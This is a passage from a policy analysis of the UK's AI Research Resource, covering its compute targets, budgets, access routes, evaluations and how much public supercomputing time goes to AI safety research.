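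DSIT used the word three times in the Roadmap, once in a list of subjects on which scientists collaborate across borders and twice in a paragraph about AISI. "Growth" appears about ten times, not counting the many references to AI Growth Zones, where the government helps companies build large data centres. "Sovereign" and "sovereignty" appear about twenty times, not counting the name of the Sovereign AI Unit, a new body that Clifford had proposed to back British AI companies. "Security" appears about a dozen times, not counting AISI's new name, and mostly refers to protecting data, computers or the country, rarely to dangerous AI.

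These counts are a crude measure, because the Roadmap also covers power stations and private data centres, which have little to do with AISI. Press releases about new AIRR supercomputers make a fairer comparison. In June 2026, ministers announced a £750 million supercomputer in *A decisive shift to power British AI*. They gave growth, jobs, national security and competitiveness as their reasons, and did not mention AI safety or AISI.

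The official guidance for prospective AIRR users is similar. In it, the UK government describes the resource as "crucial for the acceleration of AI innovation and the government's growth agenda" and requires every project to aim to deliver benefits within the UK. The page, last updated in June 2026, does not mention safety.

In the Roadmap, DSIT defined sovereignty as the ability to act independently "where it matters most", and ruled out self-sufficiency. In practice, the department wanted computers in Britain that the government can direct. Isambard-AI meets this definition even though its GPUs are American.

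In its case for sovereignty, DSIT wrote about sensitive data, supply chains and competitive advantage. It did not make the safety argument that AISI could keep studying open models in Bristol if a foreign government cut off its access to closed ones.

### What 420 AI exaFLOPS would mean

The Roadmap's target is to raise the AIRR's capacity from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. To explain the unit, DSIT imagined a billion people with calculators, who would need 665 years to do what the AIRR could do in one second. DSIT did not state the precision of the calculations. The 21 exaFLOPS figure is for calculations on numbers that can take only 256 different values, whereas a pocket calculator typically works to eight digits or more.

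The 21 exaFLOPS figure is Isambard-AI's theoretical speed at 8-bit precision, in the mode that skips zeros. It seems to exclude Dawn. Intel advertises a little over 0.8 petaFLOPS at 16 bits for each of Dawn's GPUs, so including the machine would add almost one exaFLOPS and take the total above 22. DSIT may have left it out because Dawn's GPUs have no 8-bit floating-point mode, or may simply have used the best-known figure. The 420 figure is exactly twenty times 21, which suggests that officials multiplied the existing figure by Clifford's twenty rather than adding up the speeds of planned machines.

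The number of chips this requires depends on the chip and on how DSIT counts. The AIRR needs another 399 exaFLOPS to reach the target. At the speeds that manufacturers advertise, this would take roughly:

| Chip | Advertised speed of each | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, the GPU in Isambard-AI's superchips | 4 petaFLOPS at 8 bits, skipping zeros | 100,000 |
| AMD MI355X, used in Zenith | 10 petaFLOPS at 8 bits, skipping zeros | 40,000 |
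| Nvidia Rubin, the company's 2026 generation | 50 petaFLOPS at 4 bits | 8,000 |

Newer chips are faster partly because they have more circuits and faster memory, which helps almost every user. They also gain speed by calculating with shorter numbers, which helps only programs that tolerate the rounding. Moving from 8 bits to 4 roughly doubles a chip's advertised speed. If DSIT counted its new machines at 4 bits and compared the total with today's 8-bit figure, it could announce a twentyfold increase when the like-for-like increase was only about tenfold.

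A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Developers mostly use such numbers for inference (running a model after training), although some now train with them. A safety researcher who fine-tunes a model at 16 bits would get a smaller increase than the target implies. DSIT could clarify this by publishing a 16-bit performance figure for every machine.

The budget looks adequate, at least for the headline figure. Isambard-AI's hardware and data centre cost a little over £200 million, or about £10 million per AI exaFLOPS. At that price, another 399 AI exaFLOPS would cost £4 billion. DSIT has £1 billion to spend, so each pound needs to buy about four times as much computing capacity as it did for Isambard-AI. Clifford assumes in his footnotes that a pound will buy eight times as much by 2030, though he does not say how much of the gain comes from lower precision.

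He also expected the power needed per unit of computing to fall to a quarter. Twenty times the computing would then use five times the electricity, or about 25 MW if Isambard-AI's 5 MW is the baseline.

DSIT plans to spend most of the money late. The Roadmap's timeline shows about £250 million for AI computing in the stage that began in 2025 and about £750 million in the stage that begins in 2027. Annual investment should pass £300 million in 2029. If a pound buys eight times as much computing after five years, it buys about 50% more each year, so a pound spent in 2029 buys more than twice as much as one spent in 2027.

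Delay therefore makes the target easier to meet. A machine that DSIT switches on in March 2030 counts in full towards the 420, even though researchers will have used it only for testing before 2030. The total GPU-hours that the AIRR supplies between 2025 and 2030 would be a better measure of what researchers get for the money.

### Purpose-built machines, rented cloud and private partners

The Roadmap combines supercomputers that the state commissions with cloud computing that it rents. The two suit different work. Training one model on thousands of GPUs requires a very fast network and preferably a single building. Querying a finished model creates many small, largely independent jobs that can run on whatever rented machines are free. Much model evaluation is of this kind, so a team testing an open model on 10,000 prompts could rent GPUs for just a weekend.

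DSIT also wanted private companies to help design and build new machines, and perhaps to operate them, while the government kept control over access. It sought possible partners through *Expanding the AI Research Resource*, a request for information about what companies could offer. An outside operator might build faster, but it could have a conflict of interest if AISI used the machine. For example, Amazon and Google, two of the largest cloud providers, have both invested in Anthropic, whose models AISI tests.

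The plan for the £750 million machine gives private companies a smaller role than the Roadmap suggested. Under DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), which invited organisations to offer a site, the lead bidder had to be a British body eligible for UKRI funding, with experience of running large national computing services. Companies could join as partners. DSIT wanted the investment in land, power and data centres to leave the public with lasting assets.

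A single website, AIRRPORT, was supposed to let users submit jobs, manage their data and move work between all these systems. By June 2026 people could apply for computing time through an "AIRRPortal". Moving work between machines is harder because the AIRR now uses Nvidia, Intel and AMD chips, and a program that runs well in Bristol may need changes before it runs in Cambridge.

### Allocation by national priority

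DSIT complained in the Roadmap that managers of public computers had cared too much about keeping them busy and too little about results. Its new policy favours "big bets over small wins", and one of its principles is "inclusivity, but not equality". Anyone eligible may apply, but officials should concentrate computing time on ambitious projects that serve national priorities. They may also redirect it in an emergency, such as a threat to public health or security.

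Part of the capacity goes to a general track for short projects by academics, companies and public bodies. Another part goes to scientific missions through competitions on chosen themes. DSIT's examples were engineering biology, fusion and other frontier physics, materials, medical research and quantum technology. AI safety was not among them. An independent safety researcher can still apply for general time, or to any competition whose theme fits, but the Roadmap reserves no capacity for AI safety research outside government.

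DSIT kept Clifford's idea of concentrating resources, but its Roadmap does not mention the programme directors he wanted to put in charge of it.

The Roadmap also left out a proposal that GovAI's researchers made to the Future of Compute panel in 2022, that larger awards should bring closer scrutiny of what the user intends to build. This omission is more serious because the new policy deliberately favours large projects. A training run of 10^26 FLOPs would take about 530 days on all of today's Isambard-AI. It would take less than a month if useful training speed rose twentyfold and one run could use the whole AIRR. Somebody might then use a public computer to train a model with dangerous abilities. Officials may check for this when they assess applications, but the Roadmap's allocation principles do not require it.

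### The guarantee to AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit

In Action 5 of the Roadmap, DSIT promised to "guarantee dedicated compute access" to both AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. AISI would use its access to evaluate models, analyse frontier risks and carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Sovereign AI Unit would give its compute to companies and projects it supports. The two bodies would decide for themselves how to divide what they received.

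This is a clearer promise than the undefined "priority access" of 2023. AISI now has its own track and can plan long experiments without competing for computer time for each one. It can also pass that time on to outside groups, as it did with Geodesic.

But the Roadmap does not give either body a number of GPU-hours, a percentage of the machines or a minimum, and it sets no rule for what happens if demand exceeds supply. DSIT's phrase "sustained capacity" could describe fifty GPUs or a thousand. DSIT also did not promise that AISI's share would grow with the AIRR. Officials could halve AISI's time and still correctly say that it had dedicated access.

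AISI also shares the guarantee with the Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million to give Britain a stake in successful AI companies. DSIT listed a partnership with Anthropic among the unit's early projects, so one part of the department was seeking closer commercial ties with a company whose models another part was testing for dangers. This gives ministers a commercial interest in good relations with the company, though it does not mean that the tests are biased.

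In June 2026 the government doubled the AIRR time available to companies backed by the Sovereign AI Unit's fund. The fund had received over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much, even if every GPU ran continuously. Sovereign AI did not publish the amount before or after the doubling, and ministers did not announce an increase for AISI at the same time. AISI may have received one privately, or may not have needed one.

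### Progress by December 2026

Most of the expansion has not happened yet, and several early dates have slipped.

| Promise | Original date | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a long-term compute strategy | Spring 2025 | DSIT published the Roadmap on 17 July 2025 |
| Choose a site and suppliers for a facility to double the AIRR | 2025 | DSIT was still looking for a host for its next large machine in August 2026 |
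| Start buying cloud computing | 2025 | The government opened a call for cloud users in July 2026 |
| Award the advance contracts for new types of chip | Summer 2026 | Ministers announced the contracts on 6 December |

Zenith in Cambridge is the only large machine to have joined the AIRR since the Roadmap, and it does not double the total. Dawn runs at about 0.9 exaFLOPS at 16 bits, or about 1.7 if one counts 8-bit integer arithmetic. The government has claimed a sixfold increase over Dawn, which would be between 5 and 10 exaFLOPS. Adding Isambard-AI gives the AIRR roughly 27 to 32 AI exaFLOPS, or 6% to 8% of the target. This total is a guess, because the government has not explained how it measured the increase.

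Cloud access is at an early stage. The UK government added a cloud access call to the AIRR's main page on 17 July 2026. When DSIT updated its search for a host on 29 July, it still described the cloud service as a future addition.

The £750 million machine is supposed to provide most of the increase. It is separate from the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which has the same budget. Ministers called the money new, but the Roadmap had set aside £750 million for AIRR expansion from 2027, so it is probably the same money. DSIT expects to open a first phase in early 2028, using up to 10 MW, and the full system in the financial year ending in March 2030, using 20 to 30 MW. These figures roughly match Clifford's assumptions about power.

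The host must have recognised security certificates, or a credible plan to get them by December 2028. That deadline could fall almost a year after the first phase opens, so AISI, which DSIT said needed computers in "trusted environments", may have to wait before using the machine for sensitive work.

More than half of the budget is for specialised chips, mostly for inference. DSIT plans to spend £150 million on novel designs and another £250 million on more specialised hardware later. The other £350 million must pay for conventional chips, the data centre and its equipment. The mix suits researchers who want to run open models many times, for example to test how an AI agent behaves when it has longer to work on a task. It is less obviously useful for interpretability or fine-tuning, because a chip designed only to run models quickly may not give researchers easy access to a model's internal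 values, and may not be able to train models at all. New chips also tend to have immature software, as Dawn's early users found with Intel's chips.

The £150 million is an advance market commitment, a government promise to buy a product that is not yet on the market if it meets an agreed specification. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the sum from £100 million and scheduled the award for that summer. By the time ministers announced the result, Keir Starmer's government had ended and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had taken over from DSIT in announcing AIRR purchases. That department's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) reports that three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, won contracts worth £146.8 million. The state is also a shareholder in Fractile and OLIX, having already invested in them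 through the Sovereign AI fund.

The ministers quoted in the announcement talked about jobs, technology companies and "reindustrialisation". The only reference to AISI came from Walter Goodwin, founder of the supplier Fractile, who was pleased that "public bodies like the AI Security Institute" would be able to use the new processors.

Two days later, the government announced £9.8 million for an "AIRR Foundry" at Durham University. The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) describes it as a supercomputer on which British companies can demonstrate their hardware to customers and investors. The Cabinet Office also reported progress on the £750 million machine but did not name a site in its list of achievements.

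### Do growth and safety compete for the machines?

Safety researchers may do better with a computer built for economic growth than with one built for safety. AISI does not need a special kind of GPU, and if the AIRR becomes twenty times larger, a much smaller share of it could provide more computing power. One per cent of 420 exaFLOPS is twice as much as ten per cent of 21 exaFLOPS. Growth is also an easier case to make to the Treasury, and ministers would probably have got far less if they had asked for £1 billion purely to study AI risks. A report for the government estimated that public spending on AI computing returns £6 for every pound, according to Salmon, whereas it is hard to put a monetary value on learning that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model.

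Clifford made a more ambitious version of this argument. He believed that countries with leading AI companies would have more influence over the technology's values, safety and governance, so Britain would need to build successful companies to make AI safer. This could be true, but it depends on what the government asks for in return for its support. The Roadmap attaches no published safety conditions to the computing time that the Sovereign AI Unit gives to companies, so the AIRR could help a British company reach the frontier without giving the government any say over how carefully it behaves.

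The case that safety lost its priority is strongest for researchers outside government. In January 2025 UKRI still cited AI safety as an example of the basic research it wanted on the AIRR. Six months later DSIT left it off the list of scientific missions that would receive their own competitions. AISI kept its priority access and got a firmer promise, but it was now one of two teams with that access instead of the only one.

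The extra capacity needed to give everyone more computing time is not due until 2028 at the earliest. London Economics, which evaluated the AIRR for the government, found that the first machines had been able to meet demand. But Salmon reports that it also saw signs of demand starting to reach the system's limits, particularly because of the new allocations through Sovereign AI. Until the new machine opens, the government has Isambard-AI, the two Cambridge machines and whatever it rents. If it doubles one group's time before then, most of the extra hours will have to come from other users.

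## Who gets computing time, and for what

Isambard-AI supplies about 42 million GPU-hours a year. These are free to users, so officials have to ration them. Most researchers and companies apply to UKRI, which runs several schemes for projects of different sizes. The government's Sovereign AI fund gives time to start-ups, and AISI has its own allocation. Permanent academic staff at the University of Bristol can also apply to their employer, according to the Isambard documentation.

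### The access routes

| Route | Open to | GPU-hours per project | Who judges applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 over 3 months | An official |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 over 3 months | An official |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Universities, companies and other organisations | 50,000 to 150,000 over 6 months | Other applicants |
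| AI for Science (closed December 2025) | Universities, companies, charities and public bodies | 200,000 to 1 million over 6 months | Two outside experts |
| AI open access (closed July 2026) | Universities, smaller companies and public bodies | 50,000 to 1.4 million over 6 or 12 months | Other applicants |
| Sovereign AI | British start-ups that the fund backs | Up to 1 million | The fund |

Gateway and Rapid Access are always open. The rules for Gateway are in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, and the rules for Rapid Access are in a separate UKRI notice of the same name. Larger awards come from occasional competitions, most recently the UK government's *AI open access call*, which also now covers the subjects that Innovator used to cover.

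A Gateway award is enough to run four or five GPUs, about one of Isambard-AI's 1,362 nodes, for three months. The largest open access award is enough to run 160 GPUs for a year, as many as all of Bristol's outside users shared until the summer of 2025.

With 10,000 GPU-hours, a safety researcher could do about a thousand short fine-tuning runs on a small model, but could not complete a single pretraining run like those in *Deep Ignorance*, which takes about 16,000 GPU-hours. An Innovator award would have been enough for three to nine of those runs, but not for the 72 models in the main poisoning experiment.

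Small companies get better terms than academics at the entry level. Rapid Access offers twice as much time as Gateway, and UKRI aims to give companies access within two weeks instead of a month. The test is also easier, because officials don't assess whether the project is novel. They check whether it is within the AIRR's scope, whether the computing would add value, and whether the paperwork raises any concerns.

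Companies have to put in money of their own, because subsidy law limits how much of a project's cost the free computing can cover. Universities are exempt from this rule. Under Gateway, the limit for a small company is 70% for a feasibility study or industrial research, and 45% for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. At the estimated public cost of £1.40 a GPU-hour, a full Gateway award is worth £14,000, though UKRI may value the hours differently. To use the full award, a small company doing experimental development would need a project costing at least £31,000 and would have to pay £17,000 of that itself.

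### One application, from proposal to login

Suppose a university researcher wants to find out how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards from an open-weight model. She has never used the AIRR, so she applies through Gateway.

She fills in a form on the AIRRPortal website with details of her project and team, and chooses Isambard-AI or Zenith. An award is 10,000 GPU-hours on either machine, but Zenith's newer chips are about two and a half times as fast on paper at 8-bit precision. However, published code for her kind of experiment is more likely to work first time on Isambard-AI's Nvidia chips.

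She then uploads two documents, one covering her organisation and legal compliance and the other containing her answers to the assessment questions. Officials score only those answers. A link to an outside website anywhere in the application makes it ineligible.

An official from UKRI or the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) checks whether the application explains what is new about the project's use of AI, what the project will produce, who will benefit, and how it supports the government's industrial strategy, its "missions" or another policy priority.

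Research on AI safeguards does not fit obviously into the government's missions or its industrial strategy. The missions include economic growth, the health service, safer streets and clean energy, and the strategy covers eight sectors, from financial services to defence. An applicant could point to the "digital and technologies" sector or to the government's own funding of AISI. UKRI's examples of suitable topics are closer to this work. They include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, and algorithms that detect bias or explain their decisions.

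Officials sort the applications into three tiers and share out the available time every two weeks. The top tier comes first, and newcomers have priority within it. When there isn't enough time for everyone, officials choose partly at random. Any time left over may go to the middle tier in the same way. Applicants who aren't chosen have to apply again.

If the applicant succeeds, UKRI sends her an offer letter and an equality monitoring form, then a link to the project. She accepts the terms by logging in. She then has three months and can't postpone the start. Once she has used more than 90% of her hours, she can ask once for 50% more. The award includes no money, so somebody else must pay her salary.

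### How the larger competitions choose

Applicants for a bigger award needed evidence that their code worked at scale. UKRI expected Innovator applicants to have already used a smaller award, according to its *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*. If they hadn't, UKRI treated the first month as a trial and held back the rest of the time until the project had proved itself, for example by using 10,000 GPU-hours.

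Applicants to the open access call review one another's proposals. Each receives up to five to score and comment on, and UKRI rejects the proposal of anyone who misses the deadline. Applicants would be tempted to mark down their rivals, so UKRI divides the proposals into pools with separate budgets, and nobody's scores can affect the ranking of their own proposal. UKRI and BIST officials make the final decision.

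This arrangement is fast. The call closed on 17 July 2026, and the first projects could start on 24 August. But it probably puts safety proposals at a disadvantage, because most reviewers will be working on subjects like medicine or fusion, and they score proposals partly on fit with the call's priority areas.

The larger competitions also score applicants on how they would handle the ethical issues in their research, while Gateway does not. This scoring is a weak version of the tiered access that Heim and Anderljung proposed in 2022. It depends on reviewers recognising the risks, and a materials scientist may not realise that a proposed biology model could help someone design a pathogen.

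UKRI and the government can also pause anyone's access to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". If AISI suddenly had to test a dangerous open model, officials could use this power to free a large part of the machine.

### Safety is eligible but not a priority

None of these routes lists AI safety as a priority. For the AI for Science competition, UKRI took the five subjects listed in the Compute Roadmap, such as medicine and fusion, and added AI-driven scientific discovery. The open access call has the same six. When the UK government ran a pilot competition for Isambard-AI in the summer of 2025, with one week to apply, it asked for work on fundamental AI research "(especially embodied AI)", biology, materials, and defence and national security. A study of AI-assisted cyberattacks could have fitted the last of these.

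Safety researchers can still apply under the open access call's "AI for scientific discovery" category, which includes new algorithms and software tools and is broad enough to cover a method of detecting backdoors. But they have to present the work as a contribution to something other than safety, and they compete with researchers whose subjects are named in the call.

A group that works with AISI can avoid all this. Geodesic's allocation from AISI for the first three months of 2026 was roughly 170,000 to 250,000 GPU-hours, more than the largest Innovator award provides in twice the time. This explains why so much of the known safety research on Isambard-AI has an AISI author. It also means that AISI's view of which questions matter strongly influences which safety research happens on the public machines, and an academic who disagrees with that view has to go through UKRI.

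### A million hours for a start-up

The Sovereign AI fund offers companies investment and computing time. Its first investment was in Callosum, which makes software for running AI systems, and it gave computing time to six other companies, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Doubleword helps customers run AI more cheaply, Odyssey builds models that predict how the physical world behaves, and Twig designs microbes in automated laboratories. The others are Prima Mente, Cosine and Cursive. If each of the six used the maximum of a million GPU-hours, together they would use about 14% of what Isambard-AI supplies in a year.

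The government hopes these awards will lead to more work like Cosine's. The company is training a large language model, partly on British data, for banks, phone companies and weapons manufacturers, Olson reports. A bank could run the model on its own servers and keep using it if an American AI company withdrew its service. Several British finance and defence firms are helping to choose the model's tasks and security standards. Cosine plans to offer it early in 2027.

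### From air pollution to dementia

Projects on Isambard-AI vary enormously in size. David Topping's team at the University of Manchester wanted to map air pollution across the UK. They retrained the European version of Earth-2, Nvidia's AI system for weather and climate, to divide the map into squares two to three kilometres wide instead of 50. The retraining took two days on eight GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours, which is less than 4% of a Gateway award and cost the public about £540. The finished model takes seconds or minutes to do work that used to take days.

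At University College London, Pontus Stenetorp's group has used more than 500,000 GPU-hours to build language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. The group is also investigating how much a model memorises from its training text and how much it learns to generalise. That question also interests safety researchers, although the University of Bristol presents the work as a language project.

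Prima Mente received a million GPU-hours through Sovereign AI. The company looks for fragments of brain cells in patients' blood and compares them with brain tissue from people who have died. It hopes to identify about 25 subgroups of Alzheimer's disease that may each need a different treatment. The University of Bristol says the company's latest model, Pleiades 2, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 80 trillion tokens.

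Those figures don't fit the award. By the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, training would take 4.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per GPU, that is 33 million GPU-hours, or most of what Isambard-AI supplies in a year. A million GPU-hours would cover only 2.4 trillion tokens. The model may use only a small part of its parameters for each token, the company may have trained it on only a fraction of the 80 trillion tokens, or the company may also have used other computers.

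### The government's evaluation

In November 2026 BIST published the first evaluation of the AIRR, by the consultants London Economics. Salmon reports that they studied how the programme was set up and its first phase of operation. They described the two machines using a world ranking from November 2025, so their evidence probably ends around then or soon after, when Isambard-AI's main system had been open for only a few months.

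Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. Cambridge had counted more than 350 projects on Dawn alone by January 2026, and the University of Bristol counted about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users on Isambard-AI a year after its launch. These counts are hard to compare because they cover different periods and may define a project differently.

London Economics also surveyed users. The vast majority thought the benefits of the AIRR were worth the time and resources it took to get access. About two fifths said it had led to new products, services or other innovations. The evaluators found other benefits, including better skills among the staff who run the machines and more cooperation between universities and companies.

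Everyone who answered as a user had already received computing time, so the survey doesn't cover researchers who applied and failed, or who never applied because their subject wasn't on the list. These users also had little reason to complain, since they had been given something valuable and might want more. The two fifths who reported an innovation decided for themselves what counted as one, and a few months is a short time to produce one.

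A survey of users cannot establish what they would have achieved without the computing time. But UKRI chooses partly at random among applications of similar quality, so in a few years evaluators could compare the publications and products of researchers who got time with those of researchers who had equally good proposals but did not. The difference would be much better evidence than users' opinions, at least for projects near the borderline. The same comparison would work for safety research if enough safety proposals had gone through the draw.

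### Was there enough computing time?

London Economics concluded that the AIRR could meet demand during the period it studied. The University of Bristol says every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. Both can be true because each call offers a fixed amount of computing time, so applicants can request far more than is available while GPUs set aside for other purposes sit idle.

By late 2026 Isambard-AI was running at more than 90% of capacity, and some applicants wanted ten times as much time as was available, according to Olson. These requests exaggerate demand, however, because the service is free. McIntosh-Smith told Olson that his team doesn't charge because charging would crowd out some socially valuable projects.

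The evaluators warn that demand indicators are "starting to already appear constrained by system capacity". Once a machine is full, its usage reflects its size rather than how much computing people want. Officials will then have to rely on surveys, forecasts and rejected applications to decide how much more to buy.

### Six pounds for every pound

BIST's companion report gives a central estimate of £6 in economic return for every pound of Britain's public investment in AI computing. The estimate covers more than Isambard-AI and Dawn, so it doesn't measure what those two machines have earned. Most of the benefits must lie in the future, because Isambard-AI had been fully open for little more than a year and a new drug takes much longer to reach patients.

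At that ratio, Isambard-AI's lifetime cost of about £300 million would produce benefits of £1.8 billion, or £6 for every pound spent. This is slightly below the Future of Compute Review's estimate of £6.40 to £19.50 for every pound.

Any estimate of this kind depends heavily on what would have happened without the spending. If researchers would have produced half of the benefits anyway on rented GPUs, the public machines added only the other half, plus whatever the researchers saved on rent. A few very successful projects can also account for most of the total, and nobody can identify them in advance.

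### The demand forecast

Technopolis estimated for BIST that the UK currently needs between 33 and 40 billion GPU-hours a year, measured in Nvidia H100s, and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031, which means demand would roughly double every year. An earlier UK government forecast had demand for advanced computing growing only 5.7-fold by 2035, or less than 20% a year. The two forecasts may measure different things, but a planner who relied on the earlier one would buy far fewer machines.

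Even the current figure is equivalent to about four million H100s running day and night. At Isambard-AI's power use per GPU, they would draw around 4 gigawatts, more than the planned output of Hinkley Point C, the nuclear power station under construction in Somerset. If the estimate is right, much of this computing must happen abroad, for instance when a British company uses an American cloud service, unless the figure includes computing that people want but don't get. The same calculation for 2031 gives about 115 gigawatts, more than twice Britain's peak electricity demand, although newer chips will need less power for the same work.

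Technopolis also estimated that national programmes meet about 15% of the UK's demand for advanced computing. This can't mean 15% of those 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours, because that would be 5 to 6 billion GPU-hours and would take about 600,000 H100s, more than a hundred times as many GPUs as Isambard-AI has. Isambard-AI's yearly output is between 0.10% and 0.13% of the total, and adding Dawn brings the share to no more than about 0.16%.

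The 15% more likely describes respondents to Technopolis's survey. It may be the share of them who use national machines, or the average share of their work that they do there. Technopolis ran the survey with London Economics (*UK High-Performance Computing for AI*), and anyone who used advanced computing could respond. The trade body techUK passed the invitation to its members (*High-performance computing for AI*). Technopolis warned that its way of inviting responses probably overrepresented users of national facilities, so 15% may be too high even as a share of users.

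The survey is more useful for comparing groups. Nearly half of respondents used local or private clusters, and companies relied heavily on commercial clouds. National facilities provided just under a third of academics' overall usage. A safety researcher at a university is therefore much more likely to depend on the AIRR than one at an AI company.

### How much of the time goes to safety?

Academic research gets about three quarters of Isambard-AI's time and companies get a quarter, according to Olson. That is roughly 31 million GPU-hours a year for academics and 10 million for companies. The split has no separate share for government, so it is unclear where AISI's use is counted. Its experiments may count as academic research, or they may be too small to change the rounded figures.

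Geodesic's allocation is the best starting point for estimating safety research's share of Isambard-AI. If its allocation in early 2026 was all on that machine, this small group could use about 2% of the machine's computing time for three months, though it may not have used it all. AISI's own staff and groups such as the one at King's College London also use the machine. If these other users together had four times Geodesic's allocation, safety research would have received about 10% of the total. A share between 2% and 10% seems plausible for that period, but the upper figure is little more than a guess.

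The University of Bristol's ten featured projects can't narrow the range, because the university chose them to show variety and doesn't report the computing time for either of the two safety projects. It does report the time for five of the other eight.

The three UKRI competitions that closed between December 2025 and July 2026 together offered 18 million GPU-hours, a little over a third of what Isambard-AI and Dawn could supply in a year. The rest includes time for Gateway, Rapid Access, Sovereign AI and AISI, but the government has not given a total for any of them.

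Calculating the share of computing time that goes to safety research would require the number of GPU-hours AISI receives, uses and passes on, and a breakdown of UKRI's awards by subject. UKRI already has a description of every project and the number of hours each applicant requested. AISI could publish a yearly total without revealing anything about sensitive experiments. The number of safety proposals UKRI turned down would be just as informative, because a small share could mean that officials preferred other subjects or that few safety researchers applied.
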